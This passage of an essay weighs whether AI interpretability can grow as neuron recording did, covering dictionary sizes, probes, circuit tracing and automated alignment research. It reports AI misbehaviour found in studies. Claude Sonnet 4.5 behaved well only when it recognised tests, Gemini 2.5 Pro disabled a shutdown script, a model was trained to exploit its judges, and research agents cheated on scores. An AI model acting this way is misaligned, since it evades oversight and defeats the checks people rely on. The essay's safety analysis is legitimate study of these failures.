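Under the rule about rare concepts, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion words would require about a billion live features, 85 times as many as Templeton and colleagues had. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must also grow 85-fold, and the computing power about 7,300-fold. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for GPT-4 grew more slowly, with the 0.65th power of the dictionary's size, which would reduce the increase in computing power to about 1,500-fold. They note that this trend cannot continue forever, because there would eventually be almost no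 examples per feature. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

### Whether larger dictionaries were more useful

Gao and colleagues tested their own dictionaries on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text, by looking for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. With GPT-2 Small, larger dictionaries generally contained better predictors, and they also beat the model's raw units. But someone who wants to recognise sentiment would normally train a detector for that purpose, which is much harder to beat.

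*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on two Gemma 2 models. The first test was steering a model's text towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. The second test was detecting whether a concept was present. The best methods included a simple one, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test.

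Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples, detected them very well. Detectors built from a few dictionary features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

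These results are strong evidence against using features where labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence about the effect of dictionary size, since both tests mainly used Gemma Scope dictionaries, which are far smaller than those for Claude and GPT-4. Some of the poor steering also came from choosing the wrong features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed that selecting features by their effect on the output, instead of by the texts that activate them, improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

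Steering can still have large side effects. In Qwen3 models, He and colleagues looked for a feature that causes the model to refuse requests. On one set of test prompts, strengthening it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's refusals of unsafe requests from 69% to 95%, but also raised its refusals of safe requests from 3% to 52%. The dictionary had only 16,000 features, and the researchers did not test whether an instruction in the prompt would have worked as well.

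Dictionaries have been more successful when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. The best example is probably OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, which investigated why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared feature activity before and after this training and found several features for misaligned characters, including one for a toxic persona. Strengthening or weakening that feature changed the model's behaviour, and the feature's activity helped predict which models would misbehave. The researchers could not have started with a linear probe, because they would first have had to decide what it should detect.

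Anthropic tested a similar use in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of pleasing the automated judges used in its training, even by exploiting their flaws. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching the training data did too, so the result does not show how much the features contributed.

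None of these successes needed a record-sized dictionary. OpenAI used 2.1 million features, an eighth as many as in its GPT-4 dictionary. Even in the work of Templeton and colleagues, many of the most striking interventions used the smallest dictionary, which supplied the features for secrecy, flattery and honesty. Strengthening the honesty feature made Claude answer truthfully that it could not forget a word on request. The larger dictionaries supplied more specific features, such as those for biological weapons and for an AI that improves itself. Size may matter a great deal if a safety team needs to find something that rare, but nobody has published a test that varies only the dictionary's size and measures how well it helps find a real problem in a large model.

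### Methods that do not count features

Some newer tools measure progress without a feature count, or use features only as a step towards something else. *Circuit Tracing* replaces part of a model with a cross-layer transcoder and draws a graph of how its features influence one another on a given prompt. The method succeeds if the graph correctly explains the model's answer. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of that work, also titled *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gives the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

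Even when a replacement model gives the same answers as the original, it may compute them differently. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test on a known circuit that GPT-2 uses to judge whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire recovered interesting structure with little human guidance, but also saw hints that different sparse models break the same mechanism into different parts. Researchers therefore still have to change the original model and check that it responds as the graph predicts.

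Another approach is to train a language model to read activations and answer questions about them in words. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt proposed this in *LatentQA* (2024), and Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended it in *Activation Oracles* (2025). A researcher feeds activations from one model into a second model and asks, for example, what the first one is hiding. Karvonen and colleagues trained the second model on varied questions with known answers, then tested it on models that had been further trained to have secret knowledge or bad tendencies. The second model could often recover this information even when it did not appear in the text, and this method performed best on three of four tasks.

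This approach has no dictionary, so nobody has to choose its size or search through millions of labels. The natural measure of progress is how often the reader correctly answers questions about models whose secrets the testers know. But a written answer can be fluent and wrong, and the reader may guess from general knowledge instead of using the activations. Researchers can at least look at the texts that activate a feature, but they need another way to confirm a written answer, such as changing the activations and seeing whether the answer and the first model's behaviour change together.

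## Whether the neuroscience record is a reason to expect compounding

The history of the electrode is a reason for optimism about AI interpretability only if five claims are all true:

1. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once compounded for decades.
2. It did so for identifiable reasons.
3. Interpretability has the same advantages: an outside industry to borrow from, a succession of methods, an agreed count and shared engineering.
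4. A higher count brings the understanding that safety needs.
5. The growth is fast enough for AI models, which companies replace every few months, whereas the brain has stayed the same for seventy years.

Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about 33%.

### The curve and its causes

Recording capacity did compound. Selective surveys and changing counting standards make the rate uncertain, but they can't account for a rise of more than a thousandfold. A more serious problem with using this curve as a precedent is that people cite it because it went up. Recording from inside neurons did not grow in the same way, and the most that Obien and colleagues found in 2015 was four cells at once in a living brain. Someone who took that as the precedent would expect interpretability to stall.

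One could fairly argue that this method stalled because every cell needs its own pipette, and that interpretability has no similar limit. The case for expecting compounding would then depend on the causes of growth rather than on the curve itself.

The causes of the growth in simultaneously recorded neurons are reasonably clear in hindsight. Researchers removed a series of bottlenecks, with growing help from the chip industry. But nobody could have used these causes to predict the timing. A neuroscientist in 2005 had no way to know when the long pause after tetrodes would end, and it ended only after Timothy Harris found the money and the factory for Neuropixels. The record therefore supports only a conditional forecast, that growth resumes when the necessary funding and manufacturing are both available.

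### What interpretability can borrow

Interpretability can benefit from the AI industry's wealth. AI companies buy enormous amounts of computing power, and their language models already describe features cheaply. But the companies use the same chips to train larger models, which need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so part of the benefit cancels out. Neuroscience did not have this problem, because advances in chip making did not enlarge the mouse brain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of model releases, although he thinks it is arguably more important. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field.

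He also appeals to neuroscientists to join. Chris Olah made a similar appeal in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, but an attendee describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays* (2026). Olah argued that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought he had misjudged his audience, because scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems had mostly moved to AI, and those who stayed wanted to understand animals. A hostile question drew applause. This is one person's account of one talk, but it suggests that neuroscience won't supply many recruits just because its methods overlap with those of interpretability.

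The two fields do share methods. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a sparse autoencoder for brain recordings that can separate a dopamine neuron's response to a reward into one part for the reward's value and another for how much the reward stands out. The work builds on several years of research at Harvard that came before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models. Mineault and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which neuroscience supplies methods for interpreting AI systems and gets better methods in return. They also propose using brain data directly, for example to fine-tune AI systems or to build models of the senses that are harder to fool. Faster recording would help with those projects even if interpretability never has its own growth curve.

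### New methods without a common scale

Interpretability has had many new methods, and at least one comparison shows rapid progress. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of GPT-4's features, makes it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022, researchers traced how a language model names the recipient of a gift, the task that Li and Subramani later used. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words and have 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They test such a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and checking that the model still does the task.

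Two dozen heads have 1,536 channels, so going down to six is a 256-fold reduction, or eight halvings in about three years. Nothing in the neuron record is that fast. But the new circuits come from models that Gao's team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The equivalent in neuroscience would be breeding an animal with a simpler brain. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder, though he guesses his team could extend the technique to existing models.

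The lack of an agreed count is a bigger obstacle. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The team found designs that reduced the reconstruction error, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant or how low it had to be. It now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

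Gao thinks the field does have good measures. One is to write explanations of when each feature is active, use them to simulate the activations, and replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. But he writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He adds that AI capabilities improved very quickly even though nobody could define general intelligence precisely.

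This defence is only partly convincing. Capabilities researchers had many imperfect tests on which scores rose from year to year. If every method scores zero on a test, it can't show a doubling or even which of two methods is better. The weaker measures can, but each has its own assumptions, and different groups prefer different ones. Electrode designers, by contrast, could disagree about what counted as a well-isolated neuron and still agree that a probe that recorded 700 of them was better than one that recorded 70.

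Interpretability does better on shared engineering. Gemma Scope and similar releases let small laboratories use dictionaries they could not have afforded to train. But these dictionaries are less reusable than a Neuropixels probe, which works in any mouse. Each dictionary is trained for one part of one model, and somebody usually has to train another when the next model comes out.

### Whether safety needs a higher count

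Even if the number of features started to compound, neuroscience gives little reason to expect understanding to grow at the same pace. Ba writes that after a decade of major advances in recording, a theory that links the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

In response to similar disappointments in AI interpretability, DeepMind's team has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a "proxy task" (a measurable version of that problem in a current model), and tries the simplest methods first.

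Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted that direction, bad behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this single direction.

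DeepMind's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers didn't need to examine the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they told the model that shutting down took priority over the problems, it always complied.

These cases count against the idea that safety depends on finding more features. But both began with behaviour that researchers had already noticed or had reason to suspect. DeepMind's team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for problems that nobody has thought to look for. In Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the team, the suggested target is to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps. That may be enough if the gaps are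 random, but dictionaries tend to miss the rarest concepts, so it is less reassuring if dangerous concepts are rare.

Gao defends the ambitious goal of understanding networks completely. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue, and together the clues can mislead, while a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming against its developers. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters because future AI will probably be very different from today's.

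A commenter on Gao's post replies that fully understanding a model is probably impossible because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. Networks also often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part did. The commenter suspects that the more modest goal of giving better answers than other methods do is much the same as the pragmatic goal.

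I think the best argument for the ambitious side comes from another commenter, who says there is a limit to what simpler methods can do. If developers find a signal of bad behaviour and then train the model to remove the behaviour, they may instead teach it to hide the signal. A deeper understanding of the model might remain reliable under more of this training, and would help developers find the cause of the behaviour.

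The two sides also disagree about how to organise research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives is the work that improved the score, which may not be the work that produced understanding. DeepMind's team leaves room for curiosity, but it aims for signs of progress within two weeks and recommends extending a project at most once before testing its value. Hubel and Wiesel had no success in their first month, so under those rules they would have been close to giving up by the end of it.

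Still, the neuroscience record supports the pragmatic side somewhat more, because larger recordings helped most when researchers had a question that needed them. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, though, and calls it "one bet among several".

### A target that keeps moving

Time is the weakest point in the comparison with neuroscience. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He bases this on the field's own recent progress, not on neuroscience. But he also thought that AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, such systems could arrive at least three years before interpretability is reliable enough to diagnose them. He hoped that export controls on chips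 would give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027 was more ambitious than his forecast.

His figures also show roughly how much growth this would take. He says Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Going from 30 million to a billion takes about five doublings. To do that in 5 to 10 years, the count would have to double every one to two years, roughly as fast as calcium imaging and several times as fast as electrodes. If only the 11.7 million live features count, reaching a billion would take between six and seven doublings.

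That calculation assumes that the model stays the same. A mouse's brain does, which is why neuroscientists could build on decades of earlier work. But suppose the number of features that researchers can find doubles every a years, while the number of concepts in the newest model doubles every b years. If they start with a share s0 of the concepts, then after t years they have

s(t) = s0 × 2^(t/a − t/b)

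Suppose 3% of a model's concepts have been identified, and the number identified doubles every 1.6 years (a), the doubling time for calcium imaging. If the model did not change, full coverage would take about eight years. If the number of concepts in the model doubled every two years (b), it would take about 40. If b were shorter than 1.6 years, the share identified would fall. The value of b is illustrative, because nobody knows how quickly the number of concepts grows, but small differences between the two rates greatly change the result.

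AI capabilities are growing quickly. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete at about three and a half months, while Stevenson and Kording's doubling time for the number of neurons recorded at once is 25 times as long. The two can't be compared directly, because a model that completes tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily contain twice as many concepts.

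Newer models are harder to interpret in other ways. DeepMind's team points out that these models work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold extended conversations, so researchers have to explain much more than one pass through the network. On the other hand, researchers could study a model's ability to recognise tests only once a model had that ability. Methods also carry over between models even when the findings don't. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That could well be true, but researchers' understanding would still be many generations behind the newest models.

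The most detailed evidence on how fast AI models are improving comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates them. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

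One large jump can also look like acceleration at the end of the neuron curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. But if the estimate is roughly right, interpretability has to speed up just to avoid falling further behind.

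### Whether AI labour could do what chip-making did

AI itself might provide the extra speed. AI agents that run experiments around the clock could help interpretability researchers, much as the work of chip engineers helped electrode designers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are currently the bottleneck in alignment research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a score of 0.97, where 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

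A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August 2026. It had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got back a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

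The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. Failing to improve on any one test would bring the whole score to zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. The best methods ranged from 26% of the possible improvement for flattery to 96% for cheating on tasks. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

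Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since they could test and revise their ideas while the people could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that a lack of ideas wasn't limiting them.

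An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, and ignoring computing costs, the same money would buy 37.5 times as many attempts. The model of McNerney and colleagues relates progress to the total number of attempts. In that model, increasing the total 37.5-fold halves a technology's cost about five times if its parts are independent, but fewer than two times if each change affects three parts. That would be a large one-time gain. Chip-making helped electrodes for decades because it kept improving, so AI labour would have to keep getting cheaper or more capable to have the same effect. At present it seems to be getting both cheaper and more capable.

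It is harder to say whether agents can do this for interpretability. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, so they could use a benchmark rather than a person's judgement to tell whether a method worked. A later version of the paper limits the claim in its title to "well-characterized" failures. A measure on which every method scores zero would give the agents nothing to improve. The lack of an agreed count already makes progress in interpretability hard to see, and it would therefore make that progress hard to automate too.

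Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they caught cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others secretly used data from the tests. Similar cheating would be harder to catch in interpretability, where a fluent but wrong explanation can look convincing. *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses the more troubling possibility that the AI doing the research is scheming, a risk that electrode designers did not face when they relied on chip factories.

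Even honest and capable agents would speed up both interpretability and the growth of models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI labour halved both doubling times in the formula above, full coverage would take 20 years instead of 40, but models would grow as much in those 20 years as they otherwise would in 40. Interpretability can also add to that growth. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several discoveries about the insides of networks that led to better models.

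AI labour would therefore have to help interpretability more than it helps capabilities. That is most likely for tasks with answers researchers can check, such as finding a goal that another team has deliberately trained into a model. Researchers could give agents a large set of such models, keep some back for a final test, and record how many hidden goals the agents find per dollar. If that number kept doubling every year, and the agents also did well on newer and larger models, interpretability would have a growth curve worth comparing with the one for neuron recording.
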